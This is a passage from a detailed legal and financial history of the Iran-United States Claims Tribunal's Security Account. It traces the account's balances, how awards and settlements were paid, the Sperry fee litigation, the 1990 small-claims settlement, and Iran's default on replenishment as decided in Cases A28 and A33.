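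Three months later the balance was below $500 million. The account had paid out at least $132 million since mid-October, more than a third of what it had paid in the previous four years.

Iran quickly gave instructions to top up the account from the interest. But the central banks involved ran into technical difficulties, and the money took several months to arrive, even though it was only moving between two accounts at the same bank. By the second shortfall, on 10 October 1986, the banks had a procedure, and the top-up went through on 27 October.

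From then until 1992, the balance repeatedly fell below the floor and Iran restored it each time. Most of the money came from the Interest Account, from which Iran had transferred $859 million by March 1992, according to the presidential reports. The rest included proceeds from oil sales and a deposit from a 1991 settlement between the two governments. On 5 November 1992, some large awards reduced the balance to $253.6 million. Iran stopped topping up the account, and it never returned to the floor. In 1996 the governments agreed to deposit part of another settlement, but this was far less than the shortfall.

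| Date | Balance of the Security Account | Payments and deposits |
|---|---|---|
| 17 August 1981 | $1 billion | Initial deposit |
| 15 October 1985 | About $632 million (calculated) | About $368 million paid so far |
| January 1986 | Below $500 million for the first time | Iran orders a transfer of interest, which takes months |
| 10 October 1986 | Below $500 million again | Interest restores the balance on 27 October |
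| 1 November 1986 | About $500 million (estimated) | About $681 million paid so far |
| Late 1986 to late 1992 | Repeatedly below $500 million, then restored | Interest ($859 million by March 1992), oil proceeds and a 1991 settlement |
| 5 November 1992 | $253.6 million | Large awards paid; regular replenishment ends |
| 22 February 1996 | Still below $500 million | Governments agree on a settlement deposit |
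| September 2001 | About $93 million | About $2.52 billion paid so far |

A floor has to cover the awards that come due while the debtor arranges its next deposit. Between October 1985 and November 1986 the account paid out about $313 million, or about $25 million a month. At that rate the $500 million floor would have lasted 20 months, which was ample even for the slow first replenishment.

The awards were less even than the average suggests. In the six months before Reagan's report of November 1986, two companies won about $91 million between them. If the account was at its floor just before the payments of November 1992, those payments took out at least $246 million, or almost ten months' worth at the earlier rate. A second batch of the same size, with no deposit in between, would have left the account almost empty. On this evidence, a $500 million floor was large enough to cover late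 payment by Iran, but it was never meant to cover Iran not paying at all.

### How much money passed through the account

The table also allows a rough estimate of how much went into the account after the first $1 billion. Whatever the account paid out must have come from the initial deposit or from later additions, apart from what was still there at the end:

additions = payments + final balance − initial deposit

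For September 2001, this is $2.52 billion + $0.093 billion − $1 billion, or about $1.61 billion. The fund had by then paid out $2.52 billion, though it never had to hold more than $1 billion for awards.

If Iran had kept the balance at its floor throughout, the final balance in September 2001 would have been at least $500 million instead of $93 million, a difference of about $407 million. The additions would have come to at least $2.02 billion. Iran and its assets had still supplied about four-fifths of the additions that the Accords required.

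At least $859 million of the $1.61 billion was interest earned on the original deposit, not new money from Tehran. That leaves at most about $754 million from oil proceeds, the two settlements and any other source, and less if Iran transferred more interest after March 1992. The original deposit and its known interest made up about 71 percent of all the money that had ever gone into the account.

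This depended heavily on interest rates. On a balance of $500 million, each percentage point of interest brings in $5 million a year. The account opened when dollar rates were very high, and they stayed fairly high for most of the decade. At 2 percent, $1 billion would have earned only about $230 million by March 1992, even if nobody had drawn on it. Iran would have needed over $600 million more from other sources to make the same deposits, and it might have stopped making them sooner. In another account with the same design, interest might cover much less of the refilling.

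The estimate of $1.61 billion has other limits. It is a net figure, so if money left the account for any reason other than paying American claimants, the additions must have been larger by the same amount. It excludes interest still in Account C and anything Iran paid claimants directly. It also treats dollars from twenty different years as equal in value, although a dollar Iran could not use in 1981 cost it more than one it deposited in 1992. The payments are rounded to the nearest $10 million, so the last digit of the total means little.

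## Turning an award into a payment

A claimant receives no money from the Security Account until someone orders the Depositary to pay it out. The process leading to that order starts with a clause at the end of the award.

### From the Tribunal to the claimant

In 1982 the American company NCR Corporation obtained an award of $250,000 against the Iranian government and an Iranian bank, Bank Mellat. *Separate Opinion of Mahmoud M. Kashani on the Issue of the Award* (Kashani, 1982), by one of the Tribunal's Iranian members, quotes the award's final clause and objects to it. Under this clause, Iran and Bank Mellat owed NCR the money, and payment from the Security Account would settle the debt. The Tribunal then submitted the award to its President "for notification to the Escrow Agent". *Award on Agreed Terms* (Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, 1990) has almost the same clause, for a payment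 420 times as large.

The President notifies Algeria's central bank, the Escrow Agent, which instructs the Depositary to pay. The money goes first to the New York Fed. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *United States v. Sperry Corp.* (1989), the New York Fed deducts a fee for the U.S. Treasury and pays the rest to the claimant.

Both banks outside the United States work under fixed instructions, so they have little to check. The Depositary can reasonably confirm that an order comes from Algeria's central bank and follows the contract's payment rules, but it has no authority to ask whether Iran owed NCR the money.

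If the banks could ask whether an award was right, the losing side would have a second place to argue its case, before bankers who had heard no evidence. Both governments would have had reason to pressure the banks, and a bank that refused a payment would have had to defend its own view of the claim. The actual arrangement leaves the decision about who deserves the money to the arbitrators, who cannot move it themselves. But the banks will also pay an award that is wrong. The Tribunal's proceedings allow no appeal, and once the money has reached an American company, Iran is unlikely to get it back.

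### Where Iran could object

Bank Markazi has no role in approving payments. A claim under Article 18(b) would concern only the banks' contract and would not reopen the award.

Kashani accepted that NCR and Iran had settled their dispute, but argued that a tribunal may not arrange the enforcement of its own decisions. He wanted winners to use national courts, which were already open to them. In the Netherlands, he wrote, this meant depositing the award with the local court and, if the loser would not pay, getting that court's permission to enforce it.

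This reading has some support in the text, but it fits poorly with Paragraph 7 of the General Declaration, which sets the money aside for "paying" claims as well as securing them. Claimants would gain much less from a fund if they had to go to court before collecting from it. The right to go to court is more useful as a fallback if the fund runs out. Kashani's procedure would also have let Iran contest each payment before a Dutch judge. The other members kept the clause, and the Tribunal was still using it in 1990.

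When the United States complained in the 1990s that the Security Account's balance was too low, Iran answered that the account had "fully and immediately" paid every award. Iran had an obvious interest in saying this, but the United States, in the Tribunal's summary of its reply, did not name an unpaid award. It argued that Iran owed claimants security as well as payment.

The two governments can agree to delay a payment. In the 1990 case they asked the Tribunal to issue the award promptly but to wait until 15 September before notifying Algeria's central bank. That was a Saturday, so the notice was due on Monday 17 September, 87 days after the award. Nothing in the award let Iran postpone the date on its own.

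Iran had far more room for delay before the Tribunal issued an award. In *Practical Aspects of Arbitrating Claims Before the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal*, Selby and Stewart complained in 1984 that Iran's filings were typically late and that it often asked for an extension on the day of the deadline. Both were State Department lawyers working on these claims, so they were hardly neutral, but the work was slow. By then the Tribunal had disposed of only about 300 of some 3,835 claims. It had decided only about a fifth of those 300 itself, and the claimants had settled or withdrawn the rest.

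### Settlements as a second route

Under the Tribunal's rules, parties who settle can jointly ask it to record their agreement as an award on agreed terms. Algeria's central bank can then have that award paid from the Security Account like any other. Without this step, the Iranian side has to pay from other funds, which Selby and Stewart describe as very rare.

In the early years, most of the money was paid out through settlements. By 1 May 1984, 91 awards had led to payments to Americans. Of these, 63 recorded settlements, worth $163 million in total, and the 28 that the Tribunal had decided itself were worth $34 million. The average settlement was worth about $2.6 million and the average contested award about $1.2 million. The share of settlements then began to fall. Reagan reported in May 1986 that 110 of 167 awards to Americans were on agreed terms. Six months later he reported 119 of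 197, so only nine of the 30 new awards recorded settlements.

Iranian agencies usually settled when they could get something besides an end to the case. Selby and Stewart mention technical help or training, renewed business with the American company, and proper papers for shares or equipment that Iran had expropriated. Other Iranian agencies sometimes delayed or opposed a deal that the agency being sued wanted.

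At first it was unclear whether the Security Account could pay for settlements. The notes between the Netherlands and Iran, published in the Tractatenblad, had left the question to the Iranian and United States governments or the Tribunal. If payment had needed both governments' consent, Iran could have blocked payment of a settlement that one of its agencies had signed. The two governments put the question to the Tribunal in Case A1, and it ruled on 14 May 1982, before it decided the disputes about interest and bank fees.

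A case note, *ITT Industries, Inc. v. The Islamic Republic of Iran* (1983), summarizes the ruling. Before recording a settlement, the Tribunal examines its jurisdiction as far as it thinks necessary. It does not review whether the amount is reasonable, but it can refuse to record a settlement that does not seem appropriate within the framework of the Algiers Accords.

Settlements needed some check because both sides may want the account to pay for something it should not. Suppose an Iranian ministry owes an American supplier $2 million and also wants $3 million of new equipment. If the two report a settlement of $5 million, the account pays for the equipment. Or the supplier could agree to an inflated sum and pass part of it back to Iran, which would release money that Iran cannot otherwise use until the last award is paid. Both schemes would hurt other claimants, who depend on the same balance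 and have no say in the settlement.

The Tribunal's practice handled the equipment problem fairly well. According to Selby and Stewart, the account could not pay for anything outside the claim as filed, so Iran had to buy new goods with other money. The parties had to subtract Iran's counterclaims before payment, so that no money from the account went to Iran. A settlement could end disputes outside the Tribunal's jurisdiction as long as the account did not pay to settle them.

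Inflated settlement amounts were harder to catch. If the claim was genuine and the company was American, an inflated amount could pass because the Tribunal did not review it. The Tribunal had good reason not to, since it could hardly judge what a claim was worth without trying it, and the parties had settled to avoid a trial. Iran also normally had a reason to bargain, because the money was its own.

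However, that incentive was weaker for a ministry spending money that Bank Markazi would have to replace. Signatures provided some control, because the Tribunal could question whether a signer had authority to act for an Iranian agency. By 1984 Iran's representative at the Tribunal wanted to sign every joint request himself, and one chamber asked for confirmation that he could act for Bank Markazi and the national oil company. These questions delayed some settlements, but by then none had failed because of them.

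Some settlements depended on later events, such as the delivery of property. The Tribunal accepted several that used payments in stages or a separate escrow agent, so that both sides met their obligations at the same time. Selby and Stewart advised the parties to agree that the money would return to the Security Account if a condition failed, and to ask the Tribunal to keep jurisdiction over the claim. Otherwise the settlement might collapse after the claimant had given up its case.

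Settling also let Iran avoid rulings that might help other claimants. In the ITT case, the American member George Aldrich published his views on expropriation even though the parties had settled. He suspected that Iran had settled partly to keep those views out of an award. The May 1982 ruling did not prevent this, and it is hard to see how it could have, because a claimant who receives an acceptable offer has no duty to continue for the benefit of others.

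### The fee and the Sperry case

Sperry Corporation was one of the first companies to use this route. It had contracts with the Iranian government and had attached Iranian assets in an American court, but it lost the attachment under the Algiers Accords. In February 1982 it settled with Iran for $2.8 million. Iran's government gave final approval on 8 July, and the Tribunal recorded the settlement as an award.

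A month before that approval, the U.S. Treasury had ordered the New York Fed to deduct 2 percent from every award to recover what the American government spent on behalf of claimants. Sperry protested and then sued. In May 1985 the U.S. Claims Court held that the general statute on government fees did not authorize the Treasury's charge.

Congress responded that August with a law that set the fee at 1.5 percent of the first $5 million of an award and 1 percent of the rest. It applied the new rates back to June 1982, so the Treasury owed claimants the difference. According to Reagan, the Treasury finished paying these refunds in December 1985, at a cost of about $2.6 million.

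Sperry now argued that the new law was unconstitutional. It won in the appeals court, which compared the deduction to the government permanently occupying someone's property. In November 1989 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision.

The justices treated the deduction as a user fee. Such a fee does not have to match what each person uses, as long as it is a "fair approximation of the cost of benefits supplied", and the government does not have to document every hour of work. Because Congress had described the fee as reimbursement, Sperry had to show that it was not, and a charge of 1.5 percent was not excessive enough to show that.

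Sperry argued that it had negotiated the settlement itself and got little from the Tribunal. The Court replied that the Tribunal, by recording the settlement, had made it binding, enforceable in any country's courts and payable from the Security Account. It added that Sperry could owe a fee simply because the Tribunal was available to it. The Court saw nothing irrational in charging only winners or in applying the fee to earlier awards. The fee had begun as a Senate amendment, and the Constitution requires revenue bills to start in the House, but the Court declined to decide whether this made the law invalid.

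Sperry's best argument was that it had never chosen the Tribunal. The government had taken away its attachment and its lawsuit, and was now charging it for their replacement. The Court answered that a reasonable fee for a service is not a taking of property, even when the payer would rather not have used the service. It also stood by its ruling in *Dames & Moore* on the lost attachments. Anyone who shared Justice Powell's doubts about that ruling could find this answer somewhat unconvincing.

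The Court was probably right about the amount, though. A 2 percent fee on the $368 million paid out by mid-October 1985 would have come to about $7.4 million, or roughly $4.8 million after the refunds. By then the United States had spent about $3.75 million on its half of the Depositary's fee and was also paying half of the Tribunal's expenses.

Through the fee, the American government recovered at least part of its half of the Security Account's cost from the claimants who won.

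For Sperry, the payment worked out as follows. The fees and net sums are calculated from the rates.

| Date | Step | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| February 1982 | Sperry and Iran agree on a settlement | $2,800,000 |
| 8 July 1982 | Iran's government gives final approval | |
| After the Tribunal records the award | The New York Fed deducts 2 percent | −$56,000 |
| | Sperry receives | $2,744,000 |
| August 1985 | Congress lowers the fee to 1.5 percent, or $42,000 | |
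| By December 1985 | The Treasury refunds the difference | +$14,000 |
| | Sperry's total receipt | $2,758,000 |

Sperry therefore kept 98.5 percent of its award, before its own legal bills. The settlement was for a single sum, with no separate amounts for interest or costs. A contested award could include both, and interest added a great deal to claims that had been pending for ten years.

### The 1990 settlement of the small claims

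Arbitrating the small claims one by one was very slow. By November 1986 the American government had filed more than 44,000 pages on them and 170 were in active arbitration, but the Tribunal had decided only five contested cases. No small claim could exceed $250,000, so the paperwork must often have cost a good part of the amount claimed. The United States wanted to settle them all for a lump sum, but Iran still refused to negotiate one.

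In 1985 Congress authorized the Foreign Claims Settlement Commission, an independent agency within the Justice Department, to divide the money if the two governments reached a settlement. They settled on 13 May 1990 for $105 million from the Security Account, and the Tribunal recorded the agreement as an award on 22 June.

The agreement went well beyond the claims still before the Tribunal. It included small claims that Americans had withdrawn, filed too late or lost because the Tribunal had no jurisdiction. It also covered loans that the U.S. Agency for International Development had made to the Shah's government.

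Under the May 1982 ruling, it could have been a problem to pay for claims that were not before the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal. The Tribunal decided that payment was allowed here because the two governments had made the agreement themselves and, by asking for the award together, had waived any objection to paying it from the account. This reasoning is sound for the governments, but other American claimants were relying on the same money, and the waiver left them to trust that Iran would replace it.

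The State Department set aside $55 million of the $105 million for the government's own loan claims and $50 million for the small claimants. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Settlement Agreement regarding small claims* (2025), only the commission could hear the small claimants' claims, and payment from the Security Account discharged them for all purposes, so Iran owed nothing more on them.

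For each claim, the commission issued a proposed decision that became final after 30 days if nobody objected. Some claimants had lost cars, jewelry or rugs, according to the Department of Justice's *Final Small Claims to Be Paid for Iranian Revolution Losses* (1995). Many other claims came from unpaid contracts for goods or for services such as teaching and medical treatment.

The Foreign Claims Settlement Commission made 1,066 awards and denied 1,422 claims, according to its *Final Report on the Iran Claims Program* (2014). It dismissed another 578 at the claimants' request or because it could not find the claimants. The awards came to $41.6 million in principal, an average of about $39,000. The commission added simple interest at 10 percent a year, which after so long came to more than the principal.

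The Treasury paid successful claimants in stages. Each first received up to $10,000 of principal, and in 1992 another 7 percent of the remaining principal. The Treasury began paying the rest of the principal in March 1994. It did not pay interest until the commission had finished in February 1995, because the law required it to pay all principal first.

| The small claimants' share | Amount |
|---|---|
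| Initial fund, 1990 | $50,000,000 |
| Earnings from Treasury securities | +$7,822,759 |
| Deduction for the government's expenses (calculated) | −$525,000 |
| Available for claimants (calculated) | $57,297,759 |
| Principal awarded and paid | $41,570,936 |
| Interest awarded | $44,984,859 |
| Interest paid, at 34.96 percent (calculated) | $15,726,824 |

The commission describes the deduction as 1.5 percent, which would be $750,000 on $50 million, but the payments leave a gap of only $525,000. That gap matches the two rates in the 1985 law, which give $75,000 on the first $5 million and $450,000 on the remaining $45 million. So the small claimants appear to have paid the same fee as Sperry, charged on their fund as if it were one large award.

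Altogether the claimants received about 66 percent of what the commission had awarded them, in effect earning a little over 3 percent a year in interest instead of 10. The commission considered this a good result compared with its other programs. Some claimants disagreed, and in April 1995 a group of 19, later 22, sued the American government. They argued that the settlement had taken their claims without fair compensation and that taxpayers should make up the rest.

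Another $29 million would have paid all the interest. The State Department could have covered this by taking less for the loans, though those were also real debts, owed to American taxpayers. Any award on the late and dismissed claims also left less for everyone else's interest.

Even so, the lump sum was probably better for most small claimants than continuing at the Tribunal. A claimant who won there would have received full interest, less the fee, but at the Tribunal's pace most claimants would have waited many more years for a decision. The commission processed more than 3,000 claims in less than five years.

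## When the debtor stops topping up

Awards and settlements repeatedly drew down the Security Account, and for years Iran replenished it. President Bill Clinton (1993) reported to Congress that the balance had fallen below $500 million 36 times by the end of March 1993. Iran did not restore the balance after the 36th time.

### The default and the American claim

Iran made its last regular deposit on 8 October 1992, according to a 1995 presidential report on the US government's govinfo website. On 5 November, payments on several large awards reduced the balance to $253.6 million. The Depositary notified the other three banks by telex the same day, which required Bank Markazi to make up the difference promptly, but it did not do so. In January 1993, the agent representing the United States before the Tribunal wrote to the Iranian agent urging "immediate steps". On 29 September 1993, the United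 States and the New York Fed brought Case A28 against Iran and Bank Markazi.

Topping up had become more expensive for Iran by the time it stopped. Most of its earlier deposits came from the Interest Account, and Iran could not have used that money for anything else until the Security Account closed. The White House (1994) put the total of these transfers at $874 million, only about $15 million more than the total in March 1992. In April 1995 the Interest Account held just $25 million, while the Security Account was $309 million short of its floor. To fill the gap, Iran would have needed oil revenue or other money that it could have spent elsewhere. The timing is consistent with Iran having stopped for this reason, but does not prove it.

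The Tribunal took more than seven years to decide the case. Iran filed its defense in August 1995, the hearing was in November 1999, and the decision came on 19 December 2000. Meanwhile the Tribunal kept deciding or dismissing the claims that the account secured. The American member Richard Mosk wrote in *Concurring Opinion of Richard M. Mosk* (2000) that Americans still had more than $1.5 billion in claims outstanding when Iran stopped replenishing the account. By the hearing, Iran counted only two private claims. Its main defense was that the account already held enough money, and the delay had made that defense much stronger than it was in 1992.

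### A fixed floor or a sufficient balance

Paragraph 7 of the General Declaration limits the account to the "sole purpose" of securing and paying claims against Iran. Iran argued that it had to replenish the account only as far as this purpose required. The account had paid every award, and the two remaining private claims were worth at most $62 million before interest. Iran said that adding hundreds of millions of dollars would therefore punish it without helping anyone. It also argued that the burden was on the United States to show that the balance was too small.

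Iran also found some support in the wording. When the account closes, Iran receives "any amount remaining". Iran argued that if the drafters had expected the account to hold at least $500 million until the end, they would have written that Iran would receive the $500 million.

The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal rejected all of these arguments. It found the text of Paragraph 7 clear: Iran had to keep $500 million in the account until the President certified that Iran had satisfied every award. A treaty's purpose can help explain an unclear term, but it cannot replace a clear one. In any case, Iran had described only half of the purpose. The account had to secure claims as well as pay them, and the minimum balance secured them. The phrase "any amount remaining" covers every case, since the last award might leave more than $500 million, less than that or nothing.

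The Tribunal added that nobody could have verified Iran's argument without deciding all the remaining cases. Mosk thought the two governments' disagreement over the value of those cases was a good reason to have a fixed number. He also pointed out that either government could bring new disputes about the Accords at any time, so the list of possible awards was never final.

This practical point is sound, but the Tribunal overstated it. A claimant rarely wins more than it asks for, plus interest and costs, so the amounts claimed gave a usable upper limit for the two private claims, and the balance was above Iran's figure for them. The uncertainty came from an American counterclaim in Case B1, which the United States valued at more than $500 million. Iran argued that a counterclaim is not a "claim" and that this one could at most reduce what the United States owed. The Tribunal answered that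 the account had to remain in place until Iran had satisfied all awards against it, and that a counterclaim might still lead to such an award. It left the merits of the counterclaim for later. If the Accords had excluded counterclaims, it would have been workable by 1999 to test whether the balance was sufficient.

Iran also called the result absurd, since it would have to tie up far more money than the remaining claims could require. Mosk replied that lenders often end up with more security than they are owed, because the borrower pays down a loan while the collateral stays the same. He added that for years the claims against Iran had far exceeded $1 billion, and American claimants had accepted an account that covered only part of them.

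The best answer to the charge that the fixed floor was unfair is that Iran had already benefited from it. In the early years, when claims were high, a floor that matched them would have cost Iran several billion dollars. Iran asked for a matching floor once claims were low, when the fixed floor favored the claimants and a matching one was cheaper.

### Changed circumstances and approximate performance

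Iran had other defenses in case the Tribunal found the text clear. It said that low oil prices and the long war with Iraq had made it harder to replenish the account. It also accused the United States of helping Iraq, attacking Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988, keeping trade sanctions in place and failing to return the Shah's wealth. Iran argued that these circumstances now let it choose how to meet its obligation, as long as claimants got paid, but it did not argue that they had ended the obligation.

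The Claims Settlement Declaration tells the Tribunal to take "changed circumstances" into account, but the earlier cases that the two sides cited were about contracts. For a treaty, the Tribunal applied the stricter rule in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sometimes lets a state leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. Iran had expressly said it was not relying on that rule. The Tribunal also found that the changes were foreseeable. The war with Iraq was already under way when Iran adhered to the Accords, oil prices always fluctuate, and the number of claims was bound to fall as the Tribunal decided them.

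The Tribunal did not rule on the alleged American misconduct. The United States had denied it and said that Iran was raising the same complaints in other cases. This was hard on Iran, which had to keep meeting its obligations in full while its own complaints waited. But the opposite rule would have let either government stop meeting its obligations whenever it accused the other of misconduct, and by 1993 both had made many accusations.

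Iran also used the alleged misconduct to argue for "approximate performance". The idea came from a 1956 opinion by Hersch Lauterpacht, a judge at the International Court of Justice. South Africa was obstructing international supervision of the territory that is now Namibia. Lauterpacht reasoned that when one party's conduct makes it impossible to apply a legal instrument literally, the instrument should be applied in the way closest to its main aim. Iran said that its past deposits and the adequate balance came close enough to what Paragraph 7 was meant to achieve.

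The Tribunal doubted that international law contained such a doctrine. Lauterpacht had proposed it in a separate opinion, and in 1997 the International Court of Justice had declined to decide whether it existed. Even if it did, Lauterpacht had meant it to keep a system working when a party obstructed it, and Iran was using it to excuse its own failure to pay. Payment was not impossible either, since Iran had told the Tribunal that it would replenish the account at once if an award required it. That assurance seriously weakened Iran's argument from the doctrine, though it helped its argument about sufficiency.

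Iran also argued that the Tribunal should read Paragraph 7 narrowly because the guarantee was exceptional and one-sided. The Tribunal replied that a narrow reading is at most a way to resolve ambiguity. It also did not find Iran's promise more exceptional than some American ones, such as the promise to end all litigation against Iran in American courts. Mosk gave a harsher example. The United States had given up its own claims and those of the 52 hostages over the embassy seizure, and it could not revive those claims if Iran stopped performing its obligations.

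Late in the hearing, Iran argued that no tribunal could decide the dispute, partly because the United States had suffered no measurable loss. The Tribunal disagreed, because the two governments had created it to resolve disputes about the Accords and because a party to a treaty can complain of a breach without proving damage.

### A breach without an order

The Tribunal therefore held that Iran had been in breach since late 1992. Choosing a remedy was harder. Tribunals usually award damages for a loss, but as the American member George Aldrich explained in the Tribunal's *Concurring Opinion* (2000), the United States had no quantifiable loss. Every award had been paid from the account, and although claimants had less protection against a future default, that risk had not caused any financial loss.

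The United States had asked the Tribunal to order Iran to replenish the Security Account. The Tribunal refused because it expected both governments to comply with the Accords and could not assume that Iran would remain in breach. By then, Iran had been in breach for eight years and six weeks. The members could reasonably argue that Iran had misread the treaty and should have a chance to correct itself now that the Tribunal had settled the meaning, although they had just called that meaning clear and unambiguous. Mosk thought Iran had never needed the Tribunal to explain the treaty.

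Aldrich did not think an order would have added any weight, because the Tribunal had no power to enforce one. Mosk thought the stated expectation should count as an order. He cited a procedural order of August 1998, also in Case A28, in which the Tribunal said it expected the United States to pay Iran a sum "promptly and directly", and the United States paid. This shows that polite wording can work on a government willing to comply, but Iran had already ignored a notice from the Depositary and a letter from the American agent.

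Iran had suggested that the Tribunal take a softer course by accepting Iran's promise to cover any future shortfall, telling the two governments to negotiate, or asking them for permission to decide on grounds of fairness instead of law. The Tribunal answered that none of these was a remedy for a breach. Its own response was only slightly stronger, as it declared the breach, stated its expectation and called the declaration a "partial satisfaction" to the United States.

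### Paying Iran's awards into the account

The United States had also asked for permission to pay any award it owed Iran into the Security Account whenever the account was below its floor, until the balance reached $500 million. This would not depend on Iran's cooperation. If the balance was $200 million and the Tribunal ordered the United States to pay Iran $50 million, the United States would send the $50 million to the Depositary, and the balance would rise to $250 million. The money would still belong to Iran, but Iran could not spend it until the account closed.

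The American side argued that the proposal imposed no new burden, since Iran already owed the account at least that much. The United States would gain nothing financially, because it would pay the full amount either way. Without the rule, Iran could collect its own awards in cash while withholding the security it had promised to Americans. The American side compared the proposal to a set-off, in which two parties who owe each other money deduct one debt from the other.

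Iran objected that this was "pure enforcement". The Accords leave the enforcement of awards to national courts, so in Iran's view the Tribunal could not arrange it. The Tribunal did not decide whether it had that power. It denied the request for the same reason it had denied the order, saying it could not anticipate continued non-compliance.

This reasoning is weak. The American proposal would have applied only while the account was below its floor. If Iran topped it up, the United States would have had to pay Iran directly, so the Tribunal could have granted the request without predicting what Iran would do. A better reason to refuse would have been that the Accords contain no such rule and that an award in Iran's favor is a debt to Iran, payable like any other. The word "directly" in the order of August 1998 suggests that the Tribunal was already reluctant to let American payments go into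 the account.

Two American members supported the proposal. Aldrich was ready to grant it, but he recognized it was unprecedented and might imply a lack of confidence in Iran. Mosk thought the Tribunal should have approved it, because the United States needed some remedy if Iran did not comply and this was the least drastic one available. He also suggested a narrower version, in which the Tribunal would have waited until it made an award against the United States and then allowed payment into the account in that award. This would have avoided a general ruling on enforcement, since tribunals normally have wide discretion over how a losing party must pay.

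### What Iran's pledge was worth

At the hearing in November 1999, Iran's agent promised that if the balance proved too small to pay an award, Iran would immediately add what was missing. The Tribunal wrote that it appreciated this pledge and understood why Iran saw no practical need to replenish the account, but Iran remained in breach.

The Iranian member Assadollah Noori thought the majority had been unfair. In a statement next to his signature, he agreed with the refusal to order replenishment but dissented from the finding of a breach. The account had promptly paid every award on a claim against Iran, he wrote, and the American counterclaim had been dormant for 19 years. He believed the Tribunal should have praised Iran's "twenty years of promise-keeping" instead of relying on a rigid reading of the text.

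Events supported Iran on the narrow question of payment. Judging by the balances and the known deposits, the account appears to have paid out about $213 million between 5 November 1992 and September 2001. The $253.6 million it held when Iran stopped topping it up would have covered all of this, with about $40 million left over. At the Tribunal's next hearing on the subject, in September 2003, Iran's agent could say that no private American claim remained unpaid.

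The United States had argued that the account was meant not only to pay awards but also to secure claims and keep Iran cooperating with the Tribunal until the last award. The difference between securing claims and paying awards mattered most in the early years of the default. In late 1992 the account held $253.6 million against more than $1.5 billion in claims, or about 17 cents for each dollar claimed. Many of those claims would fail or shrink, but nobody knew which. A claimant whose hearing was years away had some reason to accept a smaller settlement while there was still money to pay it. Iran would have saved money on any such settlement, and it could increase the pressure to settle just by leaving the account short. This may never have happened, but maintaining the floor would have protected claimants from that pressure in a way that the later successful payment of awards did not.

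The pledge was also weaker than a deposit because Iran would have had to honor it right after losing a case. Iran had already promised to add money in Paragraph 7, and it was breaking that promise when it offered the pledge. By 1999 the pledge was probably adequate for the two small private claims. It would have been a poor substitute for the floor in 1992, when Iran had not yet offered it.

### Whether the refusal was absolute

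When the Tribunal rejected the argument about approximate performance, it wrote that Iran's refusal to replenish since November 1992 had been "absolute". Presidential reports show this is not quite right. *Letter to Congressional Leaders Reporting on the National Emergency* (Clinton, 1996) records that Iran had $37.7 million transferred from the Interest Account to the Security Account on 24 July 1996.

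It is possible to check this transfer against the balances and the running total of awards paid, which American presidents reported to the cent.

| April 1995 to September 1996 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Security Account, 10 April 1995 | $191,219,759.23 |
| Awards paid (calculated) | −$10,849,631.52 |
| Transfer from the Interest Account, 24 July 1996 | +$37,700,000.00 |
| Other deposits (calculated) | +$15,000,000.00 |
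| Security Account, 23 September 1996 | $233,070,127.71 |

The calculation leaves exactly $15 million from another source. This is almost certainly the part of the February 1996 settlement that the two governments had agreed to put into the Security Account. The Tribunal mentioned that settlement in its description of the facts, but not the larger transfer five months later.

The two deposits totaled $52.7 million but did not begin a new series. Clinton (1998) gave a balance of $107.6 million for 30 September 1998, down $125.5 million from the previous figure two years earlier. The awards paid over those two years matched that drop to within about $1,000, so Iran had added nothing.

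The Tribunal was right to call Iran's refusal to replenish the account "absolute" if replenishing means restoring the balance to the floor. Iran never did that after 1992, and the July transfer closed only about an eighth of the gap. If adding any money at all counts as replenishing, the Tribunal overstated the refusal.

Iran gave up little by making the transfer, since it could not have withdrawn the interest. The transfer still helped claimants, because the Depositary could now pay awards from the money without Iran's authorization. Iran moved at least 87 percent of the Interest Account's balance at the time, which was money it could move easily, but did not cover the rest of the shortfall.

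A more accurate description would not have changed the ruling, though it might have slightly strengthened Iran's case for approximate performance. Paragraph 7 calls for deposits "sufficient to maintain" the floor, and $37.7 million was far too little. The approximate performance argument failed mainly because Iran was able to pay in full.

### The second case

Eight months after the decision, Iran had still not replenished the account. The United States again asked for an order in Case A28 on 30 August 2001, and the Tribunal refused on 17 September.

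Charles Brower, an American member whose reappointment to the Tribunal had taken effect that January, was not surprised by the refusal (Brower, 2001, *Separate Opinion of Charles N. Brower*). The Tribunal had declined to order anything after eight years of default, and now it had declined again after eight more months. But he thought the United States had been right to ask, because Iran might otherwise have argued that the United States had given up its right to replenishment. He wrote that Iran's breach was now "undeniably knowing" and that the Tribunal remained free to act later.

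The United States then brought a new case, A33. Iran replied that the Tribunal had already decided the matter. It argued that only the last 19 words of the 2000 decision, which denied the American requests, were binding. On this view, the finding of a breach and the stated expectation were only part of the Tribunal's reasoning. Aldrich had expected the lack of an order to make no difference, but Iran was now using it as a defense.

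The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal rejected that reading in *Decision No. DEC 132-A33-FT*, issued on 9 September 2004. It held that the whole of the earlier ruling was binding. It had denied the order solely because it expected Iran to comply, and that reason no longer applied once Iran had not complied.

They also held that a continuing breach gives rise to a new claim, citing a dispute between Peru and Colombia as precedent. In 1950 the International Court of Justice ruled that Colombia had wrongly granted asylum to the Peruvian politician Víctor Raúl Haya de la Torre in its embassy in Lima. Colombia kept him there, and in 1951 the court held that Peru could demand an end to the asylum. In the same way, the United States could bring a claim over Iran's conduct since December 2000.

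On the merits, Iran conceded that it had not followed the letter of the Accords but said it had met their purpose. It renewed its pledge and promised to keep it in force until the Tribunal had dealt with the counterclaim in Case B1. The Tribunal did not revisit the sufficiency argument. It formally requested Iran to comply, explaining that it regularly phrases its orders as requests.

At the hearing, the United States had argued that an order alone might not be enough and that the Tribunal should suspend Iran's remaining claims until Iran replenished the account. Suspension would have put pressure on Iran, which, according to Clinton's letter of 1996, was seeking more than $2 billion in a single case over undelivered military equipment. The Tribunal held that it had no power to suspend the claims, because the two governments had created it to decide them. It also refused to award the United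 States its legal costs.

The members added that the Accords did not empower them to enforce their decisions and that they had now done all they could to promote Iran's compliance.

| What the United States asked for | Case A28, December 2000 | Case A33, September 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| A finding that Iran was in breach | Granted | Granted for the period since December 2000 |
| An order to replenish | Denied, because the Tribunal expected compliance | Granted, worded as a request |
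| Permission to pay Iran's awards into the account | Denied for the same reason | Not requested |
| Suspension of Iran's remaining claims | Not requested | Denied for lack of power |
| At least $100,000 for the costs of Case A28 | Not requested | Denied |

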